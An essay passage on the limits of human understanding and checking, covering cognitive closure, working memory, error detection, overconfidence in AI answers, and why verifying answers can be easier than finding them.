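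Their example of imaginative closure is the *tesseract*, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has, even though nobody can picture one. Sliding a line sideways makes a square, sliding a square upwards makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, makes a tesseract. The cube's 8 corners give the tesseract 8 corners where the slide starts and 8 where it ends, which makes 16. The cube's 12 edges likewise give it 24, and each of the 8 moving corners traces out another edge, which makes 32.

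A reader who follows this can be as sure that a tesseract has 32 edges as that a cube has 12. If someone claims that a tesseract has 30, she can find the mistake. Imaginative closure therefore need not stop a person from checking an answer if she can break the check into steps that don't require picturing anything.

Newton's readers could test his law of gravity without picturing how it worked, and the same is true of Einstein's curved space-time. Boudry and colleagues point out that satellite navigation depends on Einstein's theory. Satellite clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on ground clocks, mostly because gravity is weaker in orbit. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so the system would soon be useless if engineers ignored the difference.

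Quantum mechanics poses a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky, because it makes extremely accurate predictions yet bewilders even physicists. If humans count as closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with excellent science, and being closed to consciousness might not prevent a successful theory of it. If humans do not count as closed to the quantum world, then their bewilderment about consciousness is only weak evidence that they are closed to consciousness. This criticism applies to only part of McGinn's case, because his argument about the two places to look for P doesn't rely on bewilderment.

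Suppose neuroscientists found a formula that could predict from a brain scan exactly what someone would report feeling. Anybody could test it by scanning people and asking them how they felt. If it never failed, we would have good reason to believe its next prediction, even if nobody knew why it worked. But the formula wouldn't answer McGinn's question of how the brain makes consciousness possible, because it would only tell us which brain states go with which feelings.

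Boudry and colleagues also doubt that scientific progress will ever stop completely. They think it will more likely become slower and more expensive, as Max Planck expected. They treat the scientific community as a single thinker that can understand far more than any of its members. Probably no one scientist understands everything involved in discovering the Higgs boson, but they hold that the community does. That may be a fair way to describe what humanity knows, but it is less help to a physicist deciding whether to believe the result, because she understands only her own part of the work and has to trust her colleagues for the rest.

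They conclude that anyone who calls a question a mystery should have to show that no combination of aids would bring people any closer to an answer. Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can list all the aids that people may one day invent. But for the same reason, nobody can show that some combination will work. The past successes of science are encouraging, but they are evidence only about questions that people were able to answer.

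### Concepts on loan

The philosopher Matthew Rellihan attacked Fodor's idea of a fixed stock of concepts more directly in 2005, arguing that people can acquire concepts by deferring to experts or instruments. In one of his examples, as Vlerick reports them, a man who knows nothing about trees can acquire the concept of an elm by applying it to whatever a botanist calls an elm. Similarly, a person can acquire the concept of an acid by applying it to whatever turns litmus paper red, and a colour-blind man can acquire the concept of red by asking his wife which things are red. None of them has to build the new concept from simpler ones, so an innate stock would not limit what they can acquire.

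Vlerick doubts that these people gain a new concept, and he seems right about the colour-blind man, who still doesn't know what red looks like. But the man has gained access to red things. He can sort his socks, remember which jumper is red, and work out that if all his red socks are in the wash, the pair in the drawer isn't red.

A man who can't tell red from brown and relies on his wife to tell him which socks are red can't correct her mistakes. If she calls a brown sock red, he puts it with the red ones without noticing. If he asked his daughter and she disagreed, he would know that one of them was wrong, but not which one. His borrowed concept of red is only as reliable as the person he borrowed it from. Someone who defers to an expert about elms has the same problem when he wants to check the expert's claim about elms.

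McGinn can accept a good deal of this. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (2021), he distinguishes being in contact with a thing from having beliefs about all its properties. He thinks people cannot conceive of what it is like to be a bat finding its way by echoes. But bats are part of our surroundings, and their experiences affect things we can observe, so we can refer to those experiences and perhaps have beliefs about them. People can also investigate how bats navigate. Around 1940, Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos let bats fly through a dark room hung with wires. The bats avoided most of the wires, but hit many more when the researchers plugged their ears or tied their mouths shut. Anybody could repeat the experiment without knowing what echoes are like for a bat.

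### Can a person understand a question but not its answer?

McGinn supports the possibility of human closure by comparing us to monkeys, which cannot grasp what an electron is. Humans might be in the same position with P. In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Daniel Dennett objects that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons because they can't understand questions about them, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness and free will.

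Dennett adds an argument from language. Fodor and Chomsky both emphasise that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett imagines a library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in under 500 pages of short English sentences. He asks why people couldn't understand that book if they can understand every sentence in it.

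This would restore full understanding if it worked, but it may fail because English words express only concepts that people have. If explaining consciousness requires a concept that nobody can form, no English book contains the explanation, and the best account in the library may not be very good. The library also holds countless books that differ from the best one by a few crucial sentences, and a reader would have to know which to believe.

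Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, sets out the objection about questions that Uriah Kriegel developed in 2003. To understand "What is John's weight?", a person doesn't have to know what John weighs, but she must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that a question's possible answers make it the question it is. If problems and solutions are related in the same way, someone who cannot conceive of any solution to a problem does not fully understand the problem. Rats, for example, don't puzzle over trigonometry, because doing so requires some grasp of it.

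The example about weight makes this look easier than it is. Every answer to that question is a number of pounds, so anyone who understands the question already has the concepts its answers need. But people can often understand a question about how something happens without having the concepts for its answer. In 1700 people could ask why children resemble their parents, and they knew roughly that an answer would have to say what passes from parent to child, but nobody had the concepts that biologists now use to describe DNA. People were later able to learn those concepts, so this is not an example of closure.

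McGinn can accept Kriegel's conclusion. In the opening footnote of his 1989 article, he admits that people find the problem of consciousness hard to state clearly, and he attributes this to the same poor grasp of the brain and consciousness that keeps them from solving it. So he could agree that people do not *fully* understand the problem but still say that they understand it well enough to be puzzled.

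Demircioğlu has answered the objection twice. His *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn's comparison with animals by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. Dennett and Kriegel rely on facts about questions and sentences, but animals also have limits unrelated to language, and Demircioğlu argues that the analogy with those limits survives. For example, a dog that has wound its lead around a lamp post clearly has a problem, but it may never work out that it should walk back the other way. In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, he replies to Kriegel alone and rejects both the objection to the analogy and Kriegel's direct argument against McGinn.

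Kriegel's point is still useful to a checker, because people who know what an answer would have to do can reject some wrong answers even if they could not recognise the right one. In 1700, a reader who had met children who looked like their mothers could have rejected any theory of heredity on which children resemble only their fathers, though she could not have confirmed a theory about DNA.

### Do unthinkable truths make sense?

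Some philosophers think this discussion rests on a confusion. Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we cannot make sense of a largely true but untranslatable language. We explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying that it is true if snow is white. We could not give such an explanation for a sentence that nobody could ever translate, and Davidson thought we have no other way to understand what it would mean for that sentence to be true. Richard Rorty had argued similarly in 1972 that the notion of a world beyond all the concepts we could ever use to describe it is empty.

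This line of thought does explain why nobody can give an example of an unthinkable truth, because anyone who stated one would have thought it. But people can still talk about such truths in general terms. McGinn (2014) writes in *Mysterianism Revisited* that "we can speak of what we cannot know." Similarly, people can say that most numbers have no name without naming one.

Fodor answers as a realist. He holds that a belief's truth depends on the world, while a creature's ability to form that belief depends on its own nature. Electrons existed long before anyone could think about them. A spider that could do philosophy might mistakenly argue that the idea of truths no spider can think makes no sense.

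Thomas Nagel gave a more careful version of this reply in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He asks us to imagine people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They have a language that we could translate into part of ours, and they know a good deal about the world, but they will never understand the general theory of relativity. If they lived alongside us, we would readily say that some truths are beyond their grasp. Nagel then supposes that nobody else exists. The theory would still be true, and these people would still be unable to understand it. A philosopher among them who argued like Davidson would wrongly conclude that no truth was beyond them.

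Nagel's reply is convincing within its limits. Davidson could say that we understand the example only because we understand relativity, and that we have no similar knowledge to rely on when we ask about ourselves. That would prevent us from describing anything we are missing, but it gives no reason to think we aren't missing anything.

Suppose the adults left behind a working satellite navigation system when they disappeared. One of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could follow its directions home every day for a year and come to rely on it, with good reason. If the satellites' clocks began to drift, she would notice that the system was sending her to the wrong street, but she could not work out why. If somebody offered her two repairs, she would have to try both to see which one got her home.

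## How much a person can hold in mind, and how well people notice their own errors

Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could study relativity forever without understanding it. But most people who fail to check something just run out of time or lose track. Fodor granted that every mind has such limits and called them boring. They may reveal little about how the mind is built, but they often determine whether an accountant finds the wrong figure on page 40.

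### Seven items or four

Miller was less sure about his famous limit of seven items in short-term memory than people remember. He noticed that people can also tell apart only six or seven categories of a simple stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone, but he suspected the match was a coincidence. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats seven as a rough estimate and argues that the real limit is three to five chunks.

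A chunk is a group of items with strong links to one another in a person's memory and much weaker links to whatever else she is holding in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to someone who sees no pattern in them, but only four to an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. The number of letters a person can repeat is therefore a poor measure of her capacity unless we know how she grouped them, so Cowan relies on experiments that make grouping difficult. For example, an experimenter can show a large array too briefly for anyone to organise it, or have people repeat one word so that they cannot rehearse a list.

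One common test uses coloured squares. A person sees them for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to say whether a particular one has changed colour. Suppose there are N squares and she can hold k of them in mind. If the square in question is one of those k, she answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses, and says "changed" with some probability g. Her chances of being right are then:

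- when the square has changed: k/N + (1 − k/N) × g
- when it has not changed: k/N + (1 − k/N) × (1 − g)

The two success rates add up to 1 + k/N, whatever g is, so her capacity k is N × (their sum − 1). If there are eight squares and she is right 75% of the time in both cases, her capacity is 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or 4.

In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) gave this test to 24 adolescents. The average capacity estimate was 4.39 when the squares appeared for 120 milliseconds and 7.01 when they appeared for five seconds. Longer viewing doesn't increase a person's capacity by more than half, so the teenagers probably used the extra time to group or recode the squares, as Cowan had suggested about other high estimates.

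Grouping explains only part of the disagreement. Morra and colleagues also used a task in which people learn to press a different key for each feature of a figure, such as its colour or shape. It gave an estimate of 5.29 for the same adolescents and more than six for adults, and for adults the estimate hardly depended on how long the figure stayed in view. The researchers suggest that in the test with squares, people use one unit of capacity to make the comparison, which the usual formula does not count. If so, a checker has to hold in mind the rule she is applying as well as the things she applies it to.

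Researchers still disagree about what kind of limit working memory has. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views. One is that people have a fixed number of slots, roughly four. The other is that people can hold any number of items but remember each less precisely as the number grows.

A page of a contract contains far more than seven items, so how a reader's memory fails matters more than whether its limit is four or seven. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list, and very rarely with a word they had not seen. A reader who makes the same kind of mistake with a lease may remember every deadline and penalty but match a deadline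 with the wrong penalty, without feeling that she has forgotten anything.

### What experts gain from chunks

Miller was more interested in chunking than in the number seven. He described how his colleague Sidney Smith had learned to recode strings of ones and zeros. One code turns each group of three into a single digit, so anyone who knows it can remember 101 000 100 111 as 5047. With practice and larger groups, Smith could repeat 40 binary digits after hearing them once.

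In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported a more extreme case. A student they called S.F. practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours, and the longest list he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and turned the digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six. Practice had given him a large stock of chunks for digits, but it hadn't increased how much he could remember of anything else. Chess masters' memory for positions is limited in the same way.

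An expert checker therefore has an advantage only when she already knows how the material is structured. An experienced auditor can take in a standard set of accounts quickly, but if a company has invented its own way of recording sales, she may have to go line by line like anyone else.

Chunking also hides detail. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates a distance to a time. A driver who reads her speed off a dial needs to think of only one quantity, but to work out how her speed would change if the same distance took longer, she has to unpack the chunk into distance and time.

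Suppose a driver travels 60 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, comes back at 30, and reports an average speed of 45 for the whole trip. A reader who thinks of the two speeds as numbers on a dial will probably accept this, since 45 is halfway between them. But the first leg took one hour and the second took two, so she covered 120 kilometres in three hours, and her average speed was 40.

### Four variables at once

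Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argued that a problem's difficulty depends on both the number of items and how people have to relate them. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford and three other colleagues, tested how many related variables people can deal with.

The researchers recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading data. Each problem consisted of a bar graph of invented results and an incomplete description, which the participant had to complete so that it matched the graph. In a problem about cakes with two variables, the description might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. With icing as a third variable, the description might add that the difference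 between carrot and chocolate is larger when the cakes are iced. A fourth variable might be whether the cakes are rich or low in fat. The reader cannot check such a description one variable at a time, because each part describes how another part changes. The researchers used unfamiliar material so that people would have no ready-made chunks.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment, quotes participants' remarks such as "I kept losing information".

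*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports a later experiment with the same kind of problem. It mainly tested whether thinking up analogies prepares people for such tasks, but the results also show how the 86 students did at each level. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had about as many words and bars in total, and did the same for four-way problems. Students attempted two problems of each type.

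| Type of problem | Students who got both right | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of two-way interactions | 75 of 86 (87%) | 24 seconds |
| Three-way interaction | 65 of 86 (76%) | 36 seconds |
| Pair of three-way interactions | 63 of 86 (73%) | 52 seconds |
| Four-way interaction | 50 of 86 (58%) | 65 seconds |

Each problem had four options, so only about five of the 86 students would have got both problems of a given type right by guessing. More than half got both right even with four variables, which suggests that mistakes become more common gradually as variables are added, rather than suddenly at four. The words and graphs stayed on the screen until the student answered, so the mistakes can't be due to forgetting what the problem said.

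Another experiment in the same article used a puzzle like a small sudoku, in which each of four shapes may appear only once in every row and column. With up to 12 seconds to look at each grid, 215 students worked out the missing shape 96% of the time when they needed only one row or column, 90% when they had to combine a row with a column, and 60% when they had to combine several of each.

Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that reasoning and short-term memory have related limits, which may be why writing things down helps with both. A reader can write down the heights of the 16 bars in a four-variable graph, then subtract the height for each frozen cake from the height for the matching fresh one, which leaves eight differences. She then subtracts the chocolate differences from the carrot ones, which leaves four, and continues until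 one number remains. If it is positive, the description is right about the direction of the last effect. This takes 15 subtractions, or 31 for a graph with five variables. Each subtraction involves only two numbers, so a patient 12-year-old could solve on paper a problem on which academics did no better than chance in their heads.

People don't always have time for this. In a press release about the 2005 experiment, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave something out, and so make the wrong decision.

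### Ten thousand steps

Someone who breaks a problem into small steps has more steps to get wrong. Suppose a reader misjudges one step in 1,000, and her errors are independent. Her chance of getting through n steps without an error is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 steps. To have a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without an error, she would have to misjudge only about one step in 95,000.

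But a reader can misjudge a step and still reach the right verdict. If she doubts a correct step, she will look at it again and probably see that it is fine. Accepting a step too readily does harm only if the step is wrong. Suppose a calculation has 10,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. A reader who misjudges one step in 1,000 will probably raise about ten false alarms, but she has a 99.9% chance of catching the mistake.

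People catch far fewer than 99.9% of the errors in long, dull material. In 1999 Raymond Panko reported an experiment in which students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Those working alone found 63% of them.

A person who rereads a text is likely to miss the same errors again, because the errors left after the first reading tend to be the ones she finds hard to see. If each reading were an independent chance to catch every error, a second reading would catch 63% of the remaining errors, for a total of 86%, and five readings would catch over 99%. Adding readers also helps less than it would if their misses were independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. When Panko's students inspected the spreadsheet in groups of three, the groups found 83% of the errors, but they should have found 95% if their misses had been independent.

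People miss some errors no matter how many times they reread. Someone who believes that (a + b)² equals a² + b² will accept every step that relies on it, even if they check again a week later.

Slips also come in clusters. A reader might make no slips on nine days out of ten, but be so tired on the tenth that she misjudges one step in 100. On average she misjudges one step in 1,000. If her slips were spread evenly across days, she would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, but because they all fall on the tired day, her chance is 90%. On that day she will make about ten slips in 1,000 steps, and rereading her work that evening will help much less than rereading it the next morning.

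Checking a result in a different way is often better than repeating the same check. A reader can check Lander and Parkin's equation by casting out nines, an old trick that repeatedly replaces each number with the sum of its digits until one digit is left. The four fifth powers become 9, 9, 5 and 4, which add up to 27, and 27 becomes 9. The total, 61,917,364,224, also becomes 9. If the two results had differed, the reader would have known there was a mistake. The trick takes a minute and catches most slips in the arithmetic, but it misses some, such as two digits copied in the wrong order, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum.

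### Overrated understanding

A reader who knows she has lost track can start again, and people sometimes do know. Halford's participants rated their confidence after every problem, and they became less confident as the number of variables grew. But they were reading graphs that plainly confused them, and people are much worse at noticing gaps in their knowledge of things that seem familiar.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. In their first experiment, Yale graduate students rated their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a question that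 depended on the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. After reading an expert's explanation, they rated their new understanding higher, so the earlier drop was not just a general loss of confidence.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The drop was smaller when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, and there was hardly any drop for recipes and film plots. One explanation is that people looking at a device can see many of its parts and work out on the spot what they do, then mistake this for an explanation they already have in their heads.

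In 2006 Rebecca Lawson tested people's understanding of bicycles and found that many made serious mistakes, such as thinking that the chain goes around the front wheel as well as the back one. Cycling experts and people with a real bicycle in front of them made fewer mistakes, but both groups still made some. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil reported in 2016 that even graduates overrated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, apparently because they didn't realise how much they had forgotten.

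Dispelling the illusion may not change people's opinions. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a political policy would work became less sure that they understood it and less extreme in their views. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments with more than 1,000 people and published the results in 2021. Participants again rated their understanding lower, but their views did not become more moderate.

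Judging whether a plan for repairing a lock will work requires understanding the lock, whereas multiplying out fifth powers requires no comparable understanding. A reader who has just read an explanation that made sense can test herself by putting it away and trying to write it out. She may stop believing that she understands the lock before she finishes the first paragraph, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to her after she has measured them.

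### Reasons for choices nobody made

A supervisor who wants to know whether a reviewer has checked a report properly might ask the reviewer why she approved it. A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues gives a reason to be wary of such answers. They showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the one the person had not chosen.

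Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26%. The others explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no difference in how certain, detailed or emotional they were.

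The same group got similar results outside the face experiment, where the choices mattered little and the task was not much like checking a report. In a supermarket, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches between two jams or two teas that they had just compared. In a 2012 experiment with 160 people, the researchers secretly reversed two of the moral statements in a questionnaire after participants had said how much they agreed with them. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

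People cannot inspect how their own perception works, so perhaps they can only guess why one face appeals to them more than another. They can check a written argument, though, because the reasons are on the page. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who didn't notice this rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong argument could see the flaw, but they hadn't looked for it while they thought the argument was theirs.

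That is encouraging for anyone who has to check someone else's work. It also suggests a supervisor will learn more by asking the reader what she looked at than by asking why she was convinced. If she says she added up the third column and got 4,180, the supervisor can check the sum.

### Judging answers written by a machine

People who use AI to answer questions should also be checking work they didn't do themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar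 results.

How much people overestimate their scores depends partly on how accurate the machine is. If a better model got all 20 problems right, someone who copied its answers and expected a perfect score would be correct. But they would be no better at finding a wrong answer when the model gave one.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answer more likely to be right. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

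Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that fluent answers lead people to stop checking when an answer "sounds right" instead of when they have tested it. The researchers argue for this effect but did not measure it. It would explain why longer explanations were more convincing.

Reviewing a lot of machine-written work may also be tiring. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI. Those who had to do a lot of overseeing reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that overseeing caused the fatigue, or how many errors the tired workers missed. If overseeing did tire them, their misses would tend to come in clusters.

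### What time and paper can fix

A person with a free week and a pad of paper can overcome most of the limits that Miller, Cowan and Halford measured. Suppose a tenant is checking her landlord's bill against a 60-page lease. She can't keep all its deadlines and penalties in mind, but she can list each penalty next to its deadline in a table so she doesn't mix them up. If a charge depends on four conditions at once, she can write out the possible combinations and go through them one by one. If she gets tired, she can stop and continue the next day.

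But the lease defines a month as 28 days, and she assumes it means a calendar month. She will read past the definition every time and fill her table with the wrong dates. Writing more down won't help her, though a friend who asked how she had worked out the dates might. She will only make the table if she suspects that she could get something wrong. If the lease seems clear after one reading, she will pay the bill without checking it.

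## Checking an answer one could not have found

The tenant could have worked out the bill herself with enough patience. People also have to judge answers they could never have worked out, and they sometimes succeed, as Lander and Parkin's readers did with the sum of four fifth powers.

### Jevons's number

In *The principles of science* (1874), the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He doubted that anyone but himself would ever know. The only method he could suggest was to try one prime number after another, which he thought would take a skilled human calculator many weeks. The numbers are 89,681 and 96,079, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying them by hand in a few minutes.

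Jevons's estimate was about right for his method. Nearly 8,700 primes come before 89,681, so at two minutes a division, someone working eight hours a day would need about 36 days to try them all. But he overlooked a faster method that Pierre de Fermat had described in the 1640s. Any odd number that is the product of two others is also the difference between two squares, so a person can factor Jevons's number by looking for a square that exceeds it by another square. The search starts at 92,825, the first number whose square is large enough, and succeeds on the 56th try. The square of 92,880 exceeds Jevons's number by 10,233,601, which is 3,199². The factors are 92,880 − 3,199 = 89,681 and 92,880 + 3,199 = 96,079.

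So Jevons was right that finding the factors is harder than checking them, but he greatly overestimated how hard they are to find because he judged by the best method he knew. Fermat's method works quickly here only because the two factors are close together.

Jevons compared working out what a scientific law predicts to multiplying, and discovering the law from its results to factoring. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he calls the discovery of a law "an operation of an inverse and tentative character". The comparison fits discovering a law better than it fits checking one. A number has only one set of prime factors, so a reader who has confirmed two primes can rule out any others, but a reader who has confirmed a law's predictions can't rule out other laws, because a different law might make the same predictions.

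*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a modern version of the puzzle. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible for anyone else, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. The security of the internet depends on this difference.

### Certificates

Jevons's two factors are a *certificate*, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it would take. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. For example, "Does 8,616,460,799 have a factor between 2 and 90,000?" has the answer "yes", and 89,681 is the certificate.

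*Polynomial time* means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² single-digit multiplications, which is 25 for Jevons's factors and a million for Cook's. Trying possible factors one after another does not take polynomial time, because every two digits added to the number being factored multiply the candidates by ten. For the product of Cook's primes, the number of candidates has about a thousand digits.

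A check that runs in polynomial time may still take a person too long. At one per second, Cook's million small multiplications would take more than 11 days without sleep, and anyone who tried would make mistakes.

The definition of NP promises nothing about "no" answers. Suppose a driver has to visit 30 towns and return home, and she asks whether any round trip is under 500 kilometres. If a colleague shows her one of 480, she can add up 30 distances and see that he is right. But if he says that no shorter round trip exists, adding up the distances tells her nothing about the others, of which there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every claim like his. (The shortest road between just two towns is much easier, and computers find it quickly.)

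Some "no" answers do have short certificates. Someone can show that 8,616,460,799 has no factor between 2 and 80,000 by producing its two prime factors with evidence that both are prime, because the number can then have no other prime factors. If the driver's colleague could always produce a similar certificate for his round trip, then every question in NP would have short certificates for its "no" answers too. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has disproved it.

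### What P against NP leaves open

*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can quickly work out the answer can ignore the certificate. Nobody knows whether every question in NP is also in P, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof either way. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. If they do, for some types of question no method can always find the answer quickly, even though a checker with a certificate can quickly confirm a "yes".

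*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that the distinction between *P* and *NP* cannot show that checking is easier than finding in general, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Even a proof that the classes differ would not show that factoring is hard, since there might be a fast method for factoring and none for the hardest questions in NP.

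We can also learn little from the theory about any given case, because it describes how the work grows in the worst cases as questions get longer. In 2006, for example, David Applegate and colleagues proved that they had found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip, a problem that someone who knew only the general theory might have thought too hard to attempt. The number of possible trips has more than 380,000 digits, but they found ways to rule out nearly all the trips together. They later published a program and data that let other people confirm the result with much less computing.

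### What the checker has to bring

In the theory, the checker is a machine that already has the question in symbols and a rule for testing certificates, but a person has to supply both herself. A certificate helps her only if she can represent the question, understands what would count as success, and can apply that standard to one part of the answer at a time.

Checking an answer one could not have found can require very little. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example of a task that takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. A child only has to look for repeats in each of the nine rows, columns and boxes, and she could do this just as well if the puzzle used pictures of fruit instead of numbers. But if she thought the aim was to make every row, column and box add up to 45, which is true of any correct grid, she would also accept a grid with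 a 5 in every square.

Sometimes nobody can state the standard an answer must meet. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) considers buying the fridge that best fits his own long-term values. He can't write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. If someone gave him a proof that a particular fridge was the best, he couldn't check it, because he wouldn't know whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

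Wentworth takes this to show that most real problems lie outside NP. One commenter objects that choosing a fridge is difficult in a different way. Counting all the solutions to a logical formula probably lies outside NP too, but anyone can describe how to do it, by trying every combination and counting the ones that work, and a fast enough computer could finish the job. Nobody can describe a calculation that picks the best fridge for Wentworth, so a faster computer would not help him. The commenter is right, and a buyer in Wentworth's position would do better to spend an hour thinking about what she cooks.

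A person may have a clear standard and still be unable to apply it to each part separately. Wentworth imagines a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that works only if every part is right. The product fails, and one worker wants to know whether he did his job properly. If each worker independently gets the part right 99% of the time, the product will fail about 63% of the time. Knowing that it failed raises the chance that this worker's part was faulty only from 1% to about 1.6%, so he learns almost nothing about his own part from the failure.

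Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a programmer with good tests can check a new program without reading it. But somebody still has to write the key or the tests, and a program can pass every test and fail in a case nobody thought to include.

### A theory from a better scientist

Chomsky's view of science implies that creatures with different minds, which Vlerick calls alien scientists, might produce theories that humans never could. Suppose one of them gave us a true theory that no human could have devised. How much could we do to check it?

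We might simply understand the alien's theory. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of theorems. Hardy would not have found most of them, but he proved some, and it made no difference who had thought of those. If the theory were like those theorems, our only limitation would have been in coming up with it, which the alien would have done for us. We would still have to compare it with its rivals, as we do with any other theory.

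We might instead be able to follow every step without seeing why the whole thing works. In 1748 Euler found a formula for writing the product of two sums of four squares as another sum of four squares. For example, 7 is 2² + 1² + 1² + 1² and 15 is 3² + 2² + 1² + 1², and the formula gives 105 as 10² + 2² + 1² + 0². Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm the formula by multiplying out both sides. One side has 16 terms, and the other has the same 16 plus 24 more that cancel in pairs. This shows that the formula always works but not why. A good explanation came only in 1843, when William Rowan Hamilton invented quaternions, four-part numbers whose sizes multiply according to Euler's formula.

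For 95 years, mathematicians were certain of a result that they could not fully explain. Multiplying out the terms proved the formula but gave no hint of whether a similar one exists for three squares. No such formula exists, since 3 and 21 are each the sum of three squares but their product, 63, is not. Following the steps of a theory about nature would show only that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, so people would have to test the assumptions separately.

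A theory might be too strange for us to follow at all and still make predictions we could test. If 300 predictions all came true, we could be 95% confident that the theory fails less than 1% of the time, as long as future predictions resemble those tested.

That condition matters a great deal. The logarithmic integral is a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. In every case that anyone has computed, the estimate is too high. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. Nobody knows exactly where this first happens, but it is somewhere below a known number with 317 digits. If the alien had told us that the estimate was always too high, we could have tested the claim for centuries without finding a mistake. Littlewood refuted it with an argument, and people can produce arguments only about claims they understand.

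Finally, we might be unable even to state the theory. Chomsky's rat cannot think about prime numbers, but somebody could paint an arrow at each junction of its maze. The rat might learn to follow the arrows and get out every time, though it would follow a wrong arrow just as readily.

People in the rat's position could only judge the scientist. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader who cannot judge a string theory textbook can find out who wrote it and whether they have been right about things she can check. This is real evidence, but she has to assume that they are as careful and honest about string theory as they are about those things. She has good reason to assume this of human authors, because she knows roughly how professors work and what happens to them if they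 make things up, but she knows nothing comparable about the alien.

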